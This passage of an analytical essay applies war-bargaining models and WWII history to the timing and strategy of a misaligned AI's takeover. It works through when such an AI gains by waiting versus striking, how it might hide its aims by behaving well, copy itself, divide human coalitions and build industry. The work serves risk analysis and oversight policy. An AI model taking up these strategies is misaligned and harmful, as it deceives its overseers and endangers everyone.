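The two amounts add up to 1 − d, which is less than the whole prize. If each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, each can expect 0.4 from fighting. Any peaceful division that gives each side more than 0.4 is therefore better for both.

In the model, wars still happen for two main reasons. The sides may disagree about who would win, so their combined expected gains from fighting exceed what there is to share. Or both may prefer a deal to war, but neither can ensure that the other will keep it. This is a commitment problem, and one of its main causes is a power shift, a foreseeable change in relative strength.

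As an invented example, suppose that A and B dispute a prize that pays 1 this year and 1 next year, and that the winner of a war this year takes both payments, less the fifth that the war destroys. A has a 90 per cent chance of winning now but only 10 per cent next year. War now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to A and 0.16 to B. If A keeps the peace, it can get at most 1 this year. Next year B could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from a war, so it would leave A no more than 0.28. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.28 to A, which is less than war now, so A attacks.

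Both sides would do better if B promised A 1.5 over the two years, since B would keep 0.5 instead of 0.16. But even if B handed over everything this year, it would still owe A 0.5 next year. That would leave B with 0.5 next year, when it could get 0.72 by going to war. B would therefore have no reason to keep the promise, and A knows this in advance.

Whether the two sides can reach a deal depends partly on the size and speed of the shift. If A's chance fell only to 50 per cent, peace could bring A up to 1.6, and a deal would be possible. Goldstein cites later work in which Fearon argues that rational opponents can often bargain their way through a gradual shift, and the political scientist Jack Levy's point that a rapid shift leaves the declining side less time to arm, find allies or come to terms. If the two sides are disputing a source of strength, such as high ground on a border, giving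 it up makes the next demand harder to refuse.

In a preventive war, the declining side attacks before power shifts so that it doesn't have to face a stronger opponent later. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 for the same reason, on a small scale. The rising side may see such an attack coming and strike first, so a power shift can give either side a reason to start a war.

### Germany in 1939

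Historians disagree about whether Germany was in A's position when it invaded Poland. Tooze thinks it was. He told the historian Laurence Rees that by 1936 the army had pushed through an arms programme that Germany could not sustain. In the autumn of 1938 the government added a plan for an air force of 20,000 aircraft, which would have taken about a third of GDP in peacetime. Germany could not afford the imported raw materials for both programmes, and in early 1939 it had to cut back just as Britain began to rearm seriously.

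The Germans therefore expected their bad position to get worse between 1940 and 1942, and Tooze thinks they were right. Hitler also believed in a Jewish world conspiracy, which by 1939 he thought was centred in the United States, so he expected American industry to back Britain and France. Germany gambled on quick victories over its neighbours to gain time to build the navy and air force it needed against Britain and the United States. Tooze says that Germany seemed to have no real answer to a war against Britain and France, and that Hitler started it because he thought the alternatives were worse. In the model, too, a side with a poor chance of winning should fight if it expects its chance to get much worse.

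Overy disagrees. In his own interview with Rees, he calls the German economic crisis "enormously exaggerated" and says that military planners meant the build-up to peak in 1943 or 1944. A post on the Axis History Forum, *The timing of the war suited the Allies economically, not Germany*, summarises a chapter in which he answers Tooze. According to the post, Overy argues that the Allies, not Germany, could not keep up the arms race in peacetime. British gold reserves fell by almost half between the spring of 1938 and the outbreak of war. Hitler could hold down what Germans consumed, but elected governments risked unrest if they tried. Britain and France also expected a blockade to wear Germany down in a long war. It therefore suited them to fight at once if Hitler insisted on attacking Poland.

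Overy's account makes most sense if Hitler expected to fight only Poland. *Flucht nach vorn*, a study of the prewar German economy, describes how plunder from such a war could have kept rearmament going until Germany was readier to fight its stronger neighbours. In *Geoffrey Wheatcroft Reviews Richard Overy's "1939"*, Wheatcroft writes that Hitler believed Britain and France would always give way in the end, although they had made it clear all summer that they would support Poland. The forum post also cites Tooze's own book, which reports that in 1939 Germany cut spending on its army and air force but increased it for a long-term naval programme. That is odd if Hitler was planning to fight Britain that year.

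A third view is that political pressure determined when Germany went to war. *Roundtable Review of Joseph Maiolo. Cry Havoc* (Trachtenberg, Horowitz and colleagues, 2011) discusses a book that blames the arms race of the 1930s for the war. Marc Trachtenberg points out that in 1938 and 1939 Nazi leaders hoped to postpone war with the western powers for some years, because Göring expected Germany's lead in weapons to be larger by then. That suggests they did not think their opportunity was already closing. Trachtenberg argues that the confrontation with Britain and France had gone so far that Hitler found it very hard to pull back.

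Hitler did say in 1937, 1939, 1940 and 1941 that time was working against Germany. Another contributor, Talbot Imlay, warns against taking this at face value. Hitler often fitted his message to his audience, which in 1938 and 1939 included generals who were uneasy about a European war. Imlay attributes the decision to go to war to Hitler's impatience to build an empire.

Tooze and Overy cannot both be right about the real balance, because one side's chance of winning can fall only if the other's rises. But both governments could have believed that delay would hurt them. The evidence that Germany had to fight in 1939 is fairly weak, because its leaders had been planning for a later war. The evidence is better for the next two years, when, as Trachtenberg argues, the prospect of American intervention limited Hitler's freedom of action and shaped his most important decisions. Even then, Imlay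 thinks Hitler could have put off the invasion of the Soviet Union if he had not wanted it so much.

In all of these accounts, Germany did not freely choose when to fight Britain and France. In Tooze's, shortages and enemy rearmament largely set the date, while in Overy's and Trachtenberg's, the war came several years before Germany's leaders wanted it. A Coordinated Axis might have waited for Italy, which told Germany in May 1939 that it would not be ready before 1943, but the Allies would also have had those four years to arm.

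### Japan in 1941

Japan's decision to attack the United States fits the model more closely. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) describes how the United States used Japan's dependence on American supplies to restrain its expansion in Asia. In 1940 the United States restricted exports of aviation fuel and stopped exports of scrap iron. In July 1941, after Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. He meant to let some oil through because he thought a complete embargo would provoke an attack on the Dutch East Indies. But officials in the State and Treasury departments refused every application for a licence, and Roosevelt did not reverse this when he found out.

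Japan imported about 90 per cent of its oil, and 75 to 80 per cent of those imports came from the United States. Its stocks would last 18 to 24 months at normal rates of use, and less if it launched a major campaign. In September the head of the national planning board told a conference held before the emperor that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilian use.

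The naval balance was also about to get worse for Japan. In 1940 Congress had ordered a 70 per cent increase in the tonnage of the US Navy, and the American industrial base was about ten times as large as Japan's. Japan had 70 per cent of the American tonnage in late 1941, and its planners correctly forecast a fall to 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944, before counting any losses. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, it was still ahead in the Pacific, with ten aircraft carriers to three.

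Japan could have ended the embargo by leaving its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdrawing from Indochina and China. Japanese leaders feared that the United States would then demand Manchuria, and perhaps Korea and Formosa (now Taiwan), and that Japan would still depend on American oil. The commitment problem here was that the United States had no obvious way to guarantee that it would not use the same pressure again. Giving up territory would also have weakened Japan in any later confrontation.

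Record calls the result the "logic of preventive war". Japan's leaders thought war was inevitable and that their chances, however poor, would never be better. They had little hope of winning a long war. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had told the prime minister in 1940 that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would happen after that. The Japanese hoped to take a ring of islands quickly and inflict such heavy losses on any attempt to recapture them that the Americans would settle.

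The model does not explain everything. Record thinks that pride mattered as much as the economic threat, and some leaders said they preferred a lost war to submission. Japan's leaders may also have been wrong that war was inevitable. Record notes that they seem not to have considered how hard it would have been for Roosevelt to get Congress to declare war if Japan had attacked only British and Dutch colonies. But the decision was reasonable as a judgement about timing. In 1941 the United States built 1,400 combat aircraft and Japan built 3,200, but in 1944 the United States built 37,500 and Japan 8,300.

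### An improving AI is the rising side

In the bargaining model, an AI that is still improving is in B's position and people are in A's. Each year of delay improves the AI's chances, so the AI gains by waiting and people have a reason to act early.

Goldstein applies this to AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. He gives three reasons to expect their power to grow. AI models improve predictably as developers train them with more data and computing power. Some abilities appear suddenly, which is dangerous because sudden shifts in power are the hardest to bargain over. AI systems may also help design better AI systems, so that each improvement speeds up the next.

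People would then find it hard to trust any agreement with such systems, because the AI could demand new terms once it was stronger. Goldstein thinks disputes over self-improvement and off-switches would be especially difficult. Letting an AI improve itself a little would give it a little more power to ask for further improvement, while an AI that accepted an off-switch would lose much of its power to insist on anything else. His main proposal for dealing with power shifts is to limit how fast AI capabilities grow, including by restricting the use of AI to improve AI.

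He deliberately leaves out systems far more powerful than people, comparing that case to humans stepping on ant-hills, where the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting and there is little to bargain about. His analysis therefore applies to the period before an AI has overwhelming power, which is when its choice of timing matters most. A superintelligence that started with few resources would still be in that period, and could use the time to build factories.

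In this respect an improving AI is more like the United States or the Soviet Union in 1941 than like Germany or Japan. Both were rearming fast and would have been stronger a year or two later, but they were attacked before they were ready. So the rising side cannot always choose when to fight either. Both countries survived the first attack because they were enormous, with factories and armies beyond the attacker's reach. An AI that ran in a few data centres might not survive a first attack, which would strengthen Goldstein's point that the rising side may strike first.

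Whether people would attack first is less certain. Japan's leaders knew who their rival was and could count its ships, but Goldstein argues that AI capabilities are unusually hard to measure. He also expects many people to assume that AI systems will always be obedient, which amounts to putting their own chance of victory at 100 per cent. People who believe this will not see themselves as the declining side. A misaligned AI could encourage the belief by behaving well, and people would then not know that there was a conflict.

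On the other hand, people might lose very little by acting early. Japan had to attack a great power, but a company that distrusts its new model can stop training it or withdraw it from use. That option becomes more disruptive as businesses and governments come to depend on the system, which is another way delay helps the AI.

### Why an AI might be unable to wait

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman says he thinks AI systems that had secretly escaped human control could gain enormously by waiting, because people would go on building computers, robots and weapons for them without realising it. But he expects that some AIs would want to act sooner, because later generations might replace them, AIs might compete with one another over when to act, or people might uncover them while they waited.

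AI as a whole may be the rising side while each model falls behind its successors. Much of what a model can do is fixed when its training ends, and its developer is usually already working on a better replacement. If the new model has different goals, the old one is in much the same position as Japan in 1941, because its chances will never be better. The old model could try to make a deal with its successor, but the successor would be stronger by the time it had to keep its side. The two would face the same commitment problem as A and B, unless they could inspect each other's goals or bind themselves in ways that governments cannot.

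Competition between AIs creates a similar pressure. Suppose two companies have each built a misaligned system, and whichever system takes control first will shut out the other. Each system then risks being shut out if it waits, even if both are improving. This could push both into acting before they are ready, and they might also expose each other.

Developers might find signs of the AI's real goals in tests, in records of its behaviour or by examining its internal workings, and then retrain it or shut it down. Its preparations for taking control might also reveal those goals. Even if it had done nothing, another system's failed attempt to take control could lead people to inspect every similar model.

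### When waiting stops paying

A simple calculation shows how large these risks would have to be. The numbers are invented. Suppose that an AI has a 20 per cent chance of taking control if it tries now and a 90 per cent chance if it tries in three years. In the meantime it faces a constant hazard *h*, the yearly rate at which people find it or replace it. Its chance of lasting three years is then e^(−3h), and it does better to wait if

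0.9 × e^(−3h) > 0.2

which means that

h < ln(4.5) / 3 ≈ 0.50

A hazard of 0.50 a year is the same as a 39 per cent chance of discovery or replacement each year, so waiting is the better choice even when the risk is quite high. An AI with a one-in-three chance of being discovered or replaced each year would succeed about 27 per cent of the time if it waited, compared with 20 per cent if it acted at once.

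In general, the limit on the hazard is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the later chance to the present one, divided by the number of years.

| Chance of success now | Chance of success later | Years of waiting | Yearly risk above which waiting no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 1 | 78% |
| 20% | 90% | 3 | 39% |
| 20% | 90% | 10 | 14% |
| 2% | 90% | 3 | 72% |
| 60% | 90% | 3 | 13% |
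| 20% | 5% | 3 | Waiting never pays |

The last row is roughly how Japan's leaders saw their position. Their chances were falling, so they had a reason to attack at once even if delay carried no other risk. A weak AI that is improving quickly has the most reason to wait, and one that is already fairly strong has less.

An AI that could act at any time would do best to wait for as long as the percentage growth in its chance of success exceeded the hazard. That growth must eventually slow, since no chance can exceed 100 per cent. At a hazard of 0.1, an AI with a 90 per cent chance would have no reason to wait more than about another year, even if waiting longer would make success certain. So it would probably act before it was sure of winning.

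The calculation treats discovery, replacement and a failed attempt as equally bad for the AI, but replacement may be only a partial loss if its successor shares some of its goals. If discovery or replacement still left the AI with a tenth of what it would gain from success, while a failed attempt left it with nothing, the limit in the example would rise from 39 to 50 per cent a year. The AI would also have to estimate all these figures and could be wrong, as Hitler was when he expected Britain and France to back down.

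The speed of replacement could matter most here. If a company replaces its leading model about once a year and each successor has unrelated goals, replacement alone produces a hazard of about 1, or a 63 per cent chance of being replaced each year. That is well above the limit in the example, so the AI would do better to act now or give up the idea. If developers train each model on the outputs of the last one, the goals may carry over, and replacement would then matter little. An AI could also try to survive by secretly copying itself elsewhere, but it might be caught doing so.

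Better monitoring, better tests and research into how models work internally would all raise the risk of discovery. Goldstein recommends more of this work for a different reason, which is that people and AI systems are less likely to fight if they agree about who would win. The risk would fall again if the AI became better at hiding as it improved. Slower progress in AI would not change the yearly risk much, but it would expose the AI to that risk for longer. If the rise from 20 to 90 per cent took ten years instead of three, a yearly risk of 14 per cent would be enough to make waiting a mistake.

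A higher hazard protects people only up to a point. If the AI in the example makes the best choice each time, its overall chance of taking control is 67 per cent at a hazard of 0.1, 37 per cent at 0.3 and 20 per cent at 0.5. At higher hazards it stays at 20 per cent, because the AI stops waiting and acts immediately. To reduce the danger further, people would have to make an immediate attempt less likely to succeed, for instance by giving the AI less access to important systems.

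The AI's own behaviour also affects the hazard. Japan lost its American oil after it moved troops into southern Indochina, whereas an AI that did nothing alarming would give people much less reason to look for it.

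## Avoiding a hostile coalition

The countries that defeated the Axis had little in common and had not planned to fight together. A superintelligence that could stop such a coalition from forming would be much less constrained by its opponents than Germany and Japan were. Premise 4 therefore depends partly on why the coalition formed and whether an AI would provoke a similar one.

Political scientists call it balancing when states act to check a country that might dominate them. States can form alliances, or build up their own strength by arming and copying the stronger country's methods. The opposite is bandwagoning, which means joining the stronger side for safety or a share of the gains.

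### What makes a country seem threatening

Stephen Walt's *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988) argues that states ally against the country that most threatens them, whereas traditional balance-of-power theory says they ally against the strongest. Walt names four sources of threat: a country's total power, how near it is, its ability to attack, and what others believe it intends. He compared his theory with its rivals using the alliances of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan, and found that threat explained these countries' choices better than power alone.

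The Cold War shows that states don't simply oppose the strongest country. Walt notes that in 1950 the United States produced about 40 per cent of the world's output and the Soviet Union only 13.5 per cent. Western Europe still allied with the United States, which was an ocean away and which few Europeans expected to invade them.

Walt also uses the coalition against Germany as an example. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union together outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1, far more than they needed to offset German power. He attributes this to Germany's aggression, which made it more dangerous even though it was weaker than its enemies. The coalition's history supports him only in part, because some of its members did not choose to join.

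### How the coalition against the Axis formed

For most of the 1930s, Germany's future enemies responded slowly and separately. Britain and France dreaded another war and distrusted the Soviet Union. France signed an alliance with the Soviet Union in 1935, but the two never agreed on joint military plans. American law restricted arms sales to countries at war. Germany was able to take Austria and part of Czechoslovakia by threats alone.

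In March 1939 German troops occupied Prague. Hitler had claimed that he only wanted to unite Germans in one country, and the Czechs were not Germans. The occupation gave him Czech weapons and factories, but its larger effect was to change what other governments believed about his intentions. Two weeks later Britain promised to defend Poland's independence. Walt writes that the sluggish response to Nazi Germany ended once events had made Hitler's ultimate aims clear.

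Even then the coalition lacked the Soviet Union. Britain and France negotiated with the Soviets that summer but failed to reach an agreement, partly because Poland refused to let Soviet troops cross its territory. In August Stalin signed a pact with Hitler, and for almost two years the Soviet Union, the great power with the most to fear from Germany, supplied it with grain, oil and other raw materials.

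In September 1940 Germany, Italy and Japan signed the Tripartite Pact, promising to help one another if a country not yet in the war attacked any of them. The pact exempted their relations with the Soviet Union, so it was obviously aimed at the United States. The three governments hoped to frighten the Americans into staying out. Instead, the pact made it easier for President Roosevelt to present the wars in Europe and Asia as a single threat, which he did in a radio address that December. The following March Congress let him supply Britain with weapons without immediate payment. American opinion had begun to shift earlier, after the fall of France, so the pact was only one cause.

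Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and within three weeks the British and Soviet governments had agreed to fight together. In December Japan attacked the United States and British territories in Asia. Germany and Italy then declared war on the United States, although the Tripartite Pact did not require this, since Japan had attacked first.

Britain's guarantee to Poland and American aid to Britain fit Walt's theory well, because both governments reacted to a threat before anyone had attacked them. The Soviet Union had armed itself, but it fits the theory badly because only the German invasion made it join the coalition.

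### Whether a cleverer Axis could have had fewer enemies

By definition, the Coordinated Axis has the same enemies as the real one. This assumption is reasonable because planning together would have made the three countries stronger without giving anyone else a reason to trust them. In Walt's terms, joint planning would have added to their total power and their ability to attack. The Tripartite Pact alarmed many Americans even though it led to very little joint planning, and a visible joint command might have alarmed them sooner.

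A single Axis command might have chosen its targets more carefully. Germany did not have to declare war on the United States, and Japan could have attacked only the British and Dutch colonies. But the American navy was already escorting convoys in the Atlantic and had orders to fire on German submarines, so restraint might have delayed war with the United States by months rather than years.

The Axis's aims were the more serious obstacle. Hitler intended to conquer Soviet land for German settlers, as he had written in the 1920s, and no diplomacy could have reconciled Stalin to that. Better planning could have postponed the war, as the 1939 pact did, or brought Japan into it from the east, but Germany could not take that land without eventually fighting the Soviet Union.

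Germany's aims conflicted less directly with Britain's survival. Hitler hoped for a settlement in which Britain kept its empire and left him the continent. The British government refused, partly because he had broken so many agreements by 1940 that it no longer believed his promises. A more trustworthy Germany might have obtained such a settlement.

The coalition therefore formed largely because of the Axis's aims and the way it had pursued them. A superintelligence with equally threatening aims would gain little from better coordination, but hiding those aims might help it a great deal.

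### How often threats go unanswered

Coalitions against an aggressor are less reliable than the outcome of the Second World War suggests. In *Unanswered Threats*, Randall Schweller calls it "underbalancing" when states fail to recognise a dangerous threat, choose not to react, or react feebly. Stangler, in a review of the book version, quotes a narrower definition, which requires that the aggressor be impossible to appease and that the state's efforts be essential to stopping it. A country that ignores a minor threat, or a threat that others can handle, is not underbalancing.

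Schweller looks for the causes of underbalancing inside each country. He considers whether leaders agree about the threat, whether the leadership and society are each united, and how easily the government could fall. His cases include Britain and France between the wars. France changed its government more than a dozen times in the 1930s, which made a consistent policy towards Germany very difficult. Schweller concludes that divided states are the most likely to underbalance.

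A larger body of evidence comes from outside modern Europe. In 2007, nine scholars published a joint study of whether states generally tend to balance or whether this was peculiar to European history, the source of nearly all earlier evidence. The results appeared in an article, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues' *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, and a book, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth's *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007). The book's eight case studies include the rise of Assyria in the ancient Middle East, Persia and the Greek city-states, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas before and after European conquest, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth report that the outcome was hegemony "over and over again", meaning that one state came to control the foreign policy of others.

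Several of the reasons they consider concern the difficulty of acting together. In an invented example, an aggressor threatens ten states, each of which would lose 100 if the aggressor won. Each state that resists loses 10 by fighting and lowers the aggressor's chance of winning by 8 percentage points. A single state that resists therefore gains 8 on average but loses 10, so it does better to leave the fighting to others. If all ten resisted, the aggressor's chance would fall by 80 points, and each state would gain 80 on average and lose 10, so every state would benefit from a coalition even though none has enough reason to join.

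An aggressor can make this problem worse. Kaufman and colleagues draw on Victoria Tin-bor Hui, who wrote the chapter on China. She emphasises that a rising power can offer some states rewards for staying out or changing sides, and can bribe officials within a state that resists. States may also be unsure which neighbour is the main danger. They may even help a distant power defeat a nearer one, and then find that they have made it dominant.

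These cases don't directly refute Walt. Kaufman and colleagues tested whether states combine against a power that might dominate the whole system, which is not always the power each state finds most threatening. If a ruler joined a distant empire against a hostile neighbour, that would fit Walt's theory, but Kaufman and colleagues would count it as a failure of balancing. Either way, the empire often ended up in control of the weaker states.

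The study also suggests why Europe may have been unusual. Kaufman and colleagues cite the historian Ludwig Dehio, who argued that powers from the edges of the European system, notably Russia and the United States, repeatedly restored its balance. In 1941 Germany had defeated or driven out every large army on the continent except the Soviet one, and the United States was across an ocean. If an AI threatened the whole world, people would have no outside power to call on.

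### How an AI might keep its opponents apart

An AI could hide its intentions more easily than the other three of Walt's four sources of threat. Germany could not take territory without revealing its aims, but an AI could grow stronger by doing work that people wanted done. In his interview with Patel, Carl Shulman describes an extreme version in which AI systems take over the computers on which people train and monitor them, and people keep building for them because everything appears to be going well.

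It would also be harder to form a coalition against an AI that was useful. Businesses and governments that depended on the AI would have to give up its services to act against it, and any that kept using it would gain an advantage over those that stopped. The United States was much stronger than its Cold War allies, but it kept many of them partly because they gained from its protection and its markets.

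An AI could also play rivals off against one another. Shulman expects it to bargain with human factions, and he assumes it could do at least as much as effective human politicians can. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI could send copies of its own code, with engineering instructions, to governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world.

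The Spanish conquest of Mexico is an example of this strategy. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. When he captured Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, two years later, he had fewer than 1,000 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies. Many came from Tlaxcala, a state that had long been at war with the Aztecs. Cortés had suffered heavy losses when the Aztecs drove him out of the city in 1520. He recovered in Tlaxcala, whose people could probably have destroyed what remained of his force.

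*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes a comparison between a country that alone had superintelligence and the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison suggests overwhelming technological superiority. Spanish steel, guns and horses mattered, and so did smallpox, which killed a large part of the population, but without local allies Cortés would very probably have lost. His success is better evidence that a small force can win by dividing its opponents than that it can defeat them all at once.

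The Tlaxcalans had reasons to side with Spain that people might not have to help a misaligned AI. The Aztecs were already their enemies, and they could hope to live well if Spain won. Spain did grant Tlaxcala some privileges, although it became a Spanish subject like its neighbours. Spain needed people to work the land and pay taxes, so it had some reason to keep its allies alive. An AI with its own robots and factories might not need people, in which case they would have less reason to trust its promises.

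However, the AI's allies would have to understand this in time. A government close to losing a war might accept help from an untrustworthy AI, as Britain did with Stalin in 1941. Other people might help an AI without knowing it. Shulman points out that an AI with stolen money could hire people over the internet under false pretences, so it would not need to persuade them to betray anyone.

### Whether capability alone would provoke a reaction

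An AI could not protect itself by hiding its intentions if people reacted to its abilities. Its total power and ability to attack would grow as it improved. If it ran on the computers of businesses and governments it might threaten, it would also be as near to them as a threat can be.

The closest research is about states that fear another state with powerful AI, rather than the AI itself. Amadori and colleagues distinguish two schools of thought. The "dominance doctrine" is that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will be able to overpower everyone else. The "extinction doctrine" is that people will lose control of superintelligence, whoever builds it. Under the first doctrine, China might balance against the United States, or the reverse, whereas under the second both would have a reason to act against the AI.

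In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how other countries might respond if the United States were about to develop AI far ahead of theirs. They think it is unclear whether such a lead would make the United States dominant, but its adversaries might attack to prevent it from gaining the lead if they believed their survival was at risk. American promises would do little to reassure them, because the United States could not credibly commit to keeping those promises once it was ahead, and a later government might have different aims. A government that intended to exploit its lead could also act with restraint until it was ahead.

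Intentions still matter in their analysis. An adversary might doubt that AI could bring dominance, that the United States would achieve it first, or that the United States would then use it to destroy other countries. Suppose the adversary gives each step a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened. It would then put the chance of its destruction at 12.5 per cent. If American reassurance lowers the chance of the third step to 20 per cent, the overall chance falls to 5 per cent, which may be too low to justify a war.

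Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put more weight on capability in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that sought dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing data centres. The threat of sabotage would deter every state from trying.

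States could stop a rival from developing superintelligence only if they noticed its progress in time and had a reliable way to stop it. Rendall and colleagues are unsure that cyberattacks would be enough. They also doubt that China or the United States would bomb a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looked harmless, especially as many policymakers may regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think preventive war would become more likely if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving one another very quickly.

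All of this work is theoretical, since no state has yet gone to war over another's AI. It gives good reasons to think that a sufficiently capable AI could alarm governments even without evidence of hostile intent, but less reason to think they would unite against the AI itself. A government that feared a rival's AI might sabotage it, which would set the system back whether it was misaligned or obedient. The government might equally speed up its own AI programme, which would give a misaligned AI more computers to use and less careful overseers.

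People and an AI could also come to fear each other directly. Rendall and colleagues describe a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other less safe. As with a power shift, either side might then strike first, even if both would rather cooperate. An AI could therefore make enemies through its abilities alone, although in practice people would fear it in this way only if they believed it had aims of its own.

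### When everyone is under threat

If people learned that an AI had aims hostile to all of them, they would have a stronger common interest than the Allies had. In 1939 Stalin could hope that Germany would exhaust itself against Britain and France, but no government could hope for a similar benefit from an AI that would eventually turn on everyone. In the example of the ten states, raising each state's loss from 100 to 1,000 makes its own resistance worth 80, eight times what the state gives up by resisting, so each would have good reason to resist even if the others did not.

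*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument with a model of two states competing to build superintelligence. Each chooses to race or pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that harms both. Winning safely has a value of 1, and *C* is the harm from the catastrophe on the same scale.

A simplified version shows how the result depends on *C*. Suppose the states are equally capable and the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one breaks the pause, assume that it wins 90 per cent of the time. It can then expect

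0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15C

This is less than 0.5 if *C* is greater than about 1.8. So a state that expects its rival to pause will pause too if it thinks losing control of AI would be at least nearly twice as bad as winning would be good.

But if the rival races anyway, and a second racer adds nothing to the risk, the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent whether the first state races or pauses. Before subtracting the expected loss from a catastrophe, which is the same either way, the first state's expected value is 0.85 × 0.1, or 0.085, if it pauses and 0.85 × 0.5, or 0.425, if it races, so it will race. A mutual pause and a mutual race are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do.

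In the full model, a high enough cost can make pausing the better choice for each state, whatever the other does. Racing is most tempting when the two are nearly level and stand to gain a lot from winning. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a pause are limited at present but improving as people take the risk more seriously. They cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Their paper has not been peer reviewed. One country's public support for a pause is also weak evidence of what rival governments expect of each other.

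Shulman also thinks the United States, the European Union, Russia and China share an obvious interest in preventing AI from overthrowing them. He fears distrust will stop them from acting on it. A country with a lead of a year or two could risk holding off on building automated armies, but evenly matched countries might build them for fear of each other. If a misaligned AI already controlled their computers, it would control those armies too.

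Governments might want AI systems to help them check whether others were keeping an agreement. When Patel asked about this, Shulman agreed that AI could help in several ways, but not if the systems were already working against their users. A coalition would have to rely on older methods of inspection or on systems it had good reason to trust.

People would also have to agree that the threat was real. Hitler published his aims more than a decade before Britain guaranteed Poland, but many governments did not believe he meant them until German troops were in Prague. The evidence against an AI might consist of test results and computer records held by a single company. If the American government warned China that a Chinese system had turned against people, China might well see the warning as an attempt to slow its progress, unless its own engineers could examine the evidence and reach the same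 conclusion.

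## Building the industrial base before any conflict

An AI that avoided provoking a coalition would gain time that it could use to build. The argument from the Axis defeat rests on an assumed material gap for both the Coordinated Axis and a superintelligence. But an actor that is short of factories can seize other people's, as the Axis mostly tried to do, or build more of its own.

### Conquest as an economic strategy

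Germany, Italy and Japan each wanted an empire that could supply everything they needed. Harrison writes that German and Japanese leaders saw their opponents' colonies as rich sources of labour and raw materials, and expected to take them over intact. If the territories conquered in 1942 had kept producing at prewar levels, they would have brought the two sides close to parity.

But a conqueror gets only a share of what a country produces after the invasion. Germany took 30 to 40 per cent of the wartime output of France, the Netherlands and Norway. If a country's output fell by a fifth after the invasion and Germany took 35 per cent of the rest, the conquest added only 28 per cent of the country's prewar output to German resources.

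Germany got far less from the east, where it had expected to find the food and materials to become self-sufficient. France alone supplied as much food as all of the occupied Soviet Union, and more industrial materials. Harrison links the difference to economic development. Rich countries had the transport, markets and administration to keep working under great strain, while the economies of poor farming regions tended to collapse. Japan had the same trouble in China. Harrison quotes a description of the occupied part as "too poor and rebellious to exploit systematically".

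Conquest also restricted the Axis's trade. Allied navies limited Germany and Italy to trading with neutral countries they could reach overland, which together were little more than half the size of the neutral countries that traded with the Allies. Meanwhile, output fell in the conquered lands and rose in the United States.

After the war the same three countries narrowed the gap by growing, but this took about 40 years. By the late 1980s, output per head in Japan and the large west European economies was 70 to 80 per cent of the American level. Harrison attributes their rapid growth mainly to how poor they had been and how much war damage they had to repair, so other countries couldn't necessarily do the same.

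### How long it takes to catch up by growing

The time needed depends on the size of the gap and the difference in growth rates. Let *R* be the rival's output divided by one's own, *g* one's own yearly growth rate and *r* the rival's. The two outputs are equal after *t* years if

e^(gt) = R × e^(rt)

which gives

t = ln(R) / (g − r)

In 1938 the Allied great powers produced 2.4 times as much as the Axis. If the Axis had grown 3 percentage points a year faster, it would have needed

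ln(2.4) / 0.03 ≈ 29 years

and would have drawn level in 1967. This was no use to governments that thought their chances were already slipping away. A moderate boost from AI would not shorten the wait much. Simulations by RAND, an American research organisation, suggest that adopting AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster, which would close the same gap in 23 years.

Suppose instead that an AI runs a sector that starts with 1 per cent of world output and doubles every year, while everything else grows at 3 per cent. The rest of the world is 99 times larger at first. Yearly doubling is a continuous growth rate of ln(2), or 0.69, so the sector matches the rest after

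ln(99) / (0.69 − 0.03) ≈ 7 years

Starting with a tenth as much would delay this by only three and a half years, because growing tenfold takes just over three doublings.

The example assumes that both growth rates stay constant, that nobody attacks the sector or cuts off its supplies, and that a unit of output is equally useful to either side. One per cent of world output is more than $1 trillion a year, so the AI would already be running a very large operation. A misaligned AI would also have to hide its goals the whole time. If people had a 10 per cent chance each year of discovering or replacing it, its chance of lasting seven years would be slightly less than even.

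The example also assumes that nobody else grows as fast. If *g* and *r* are equal, the gap never closes. People who saw the AI's sector doubling could build their own, under separate control. If they began two years after the AI, its sector would already be about 4 per cent as large as the rest of the world economy. Moving 1 per cent of their economy into the new sector would delay the AI by only about five months. If they moved more than 4 per cent, their sector would start and stay larger than the AI's, so the AI would never catch up. If they began after four years, they would need to move about 14 per cent.

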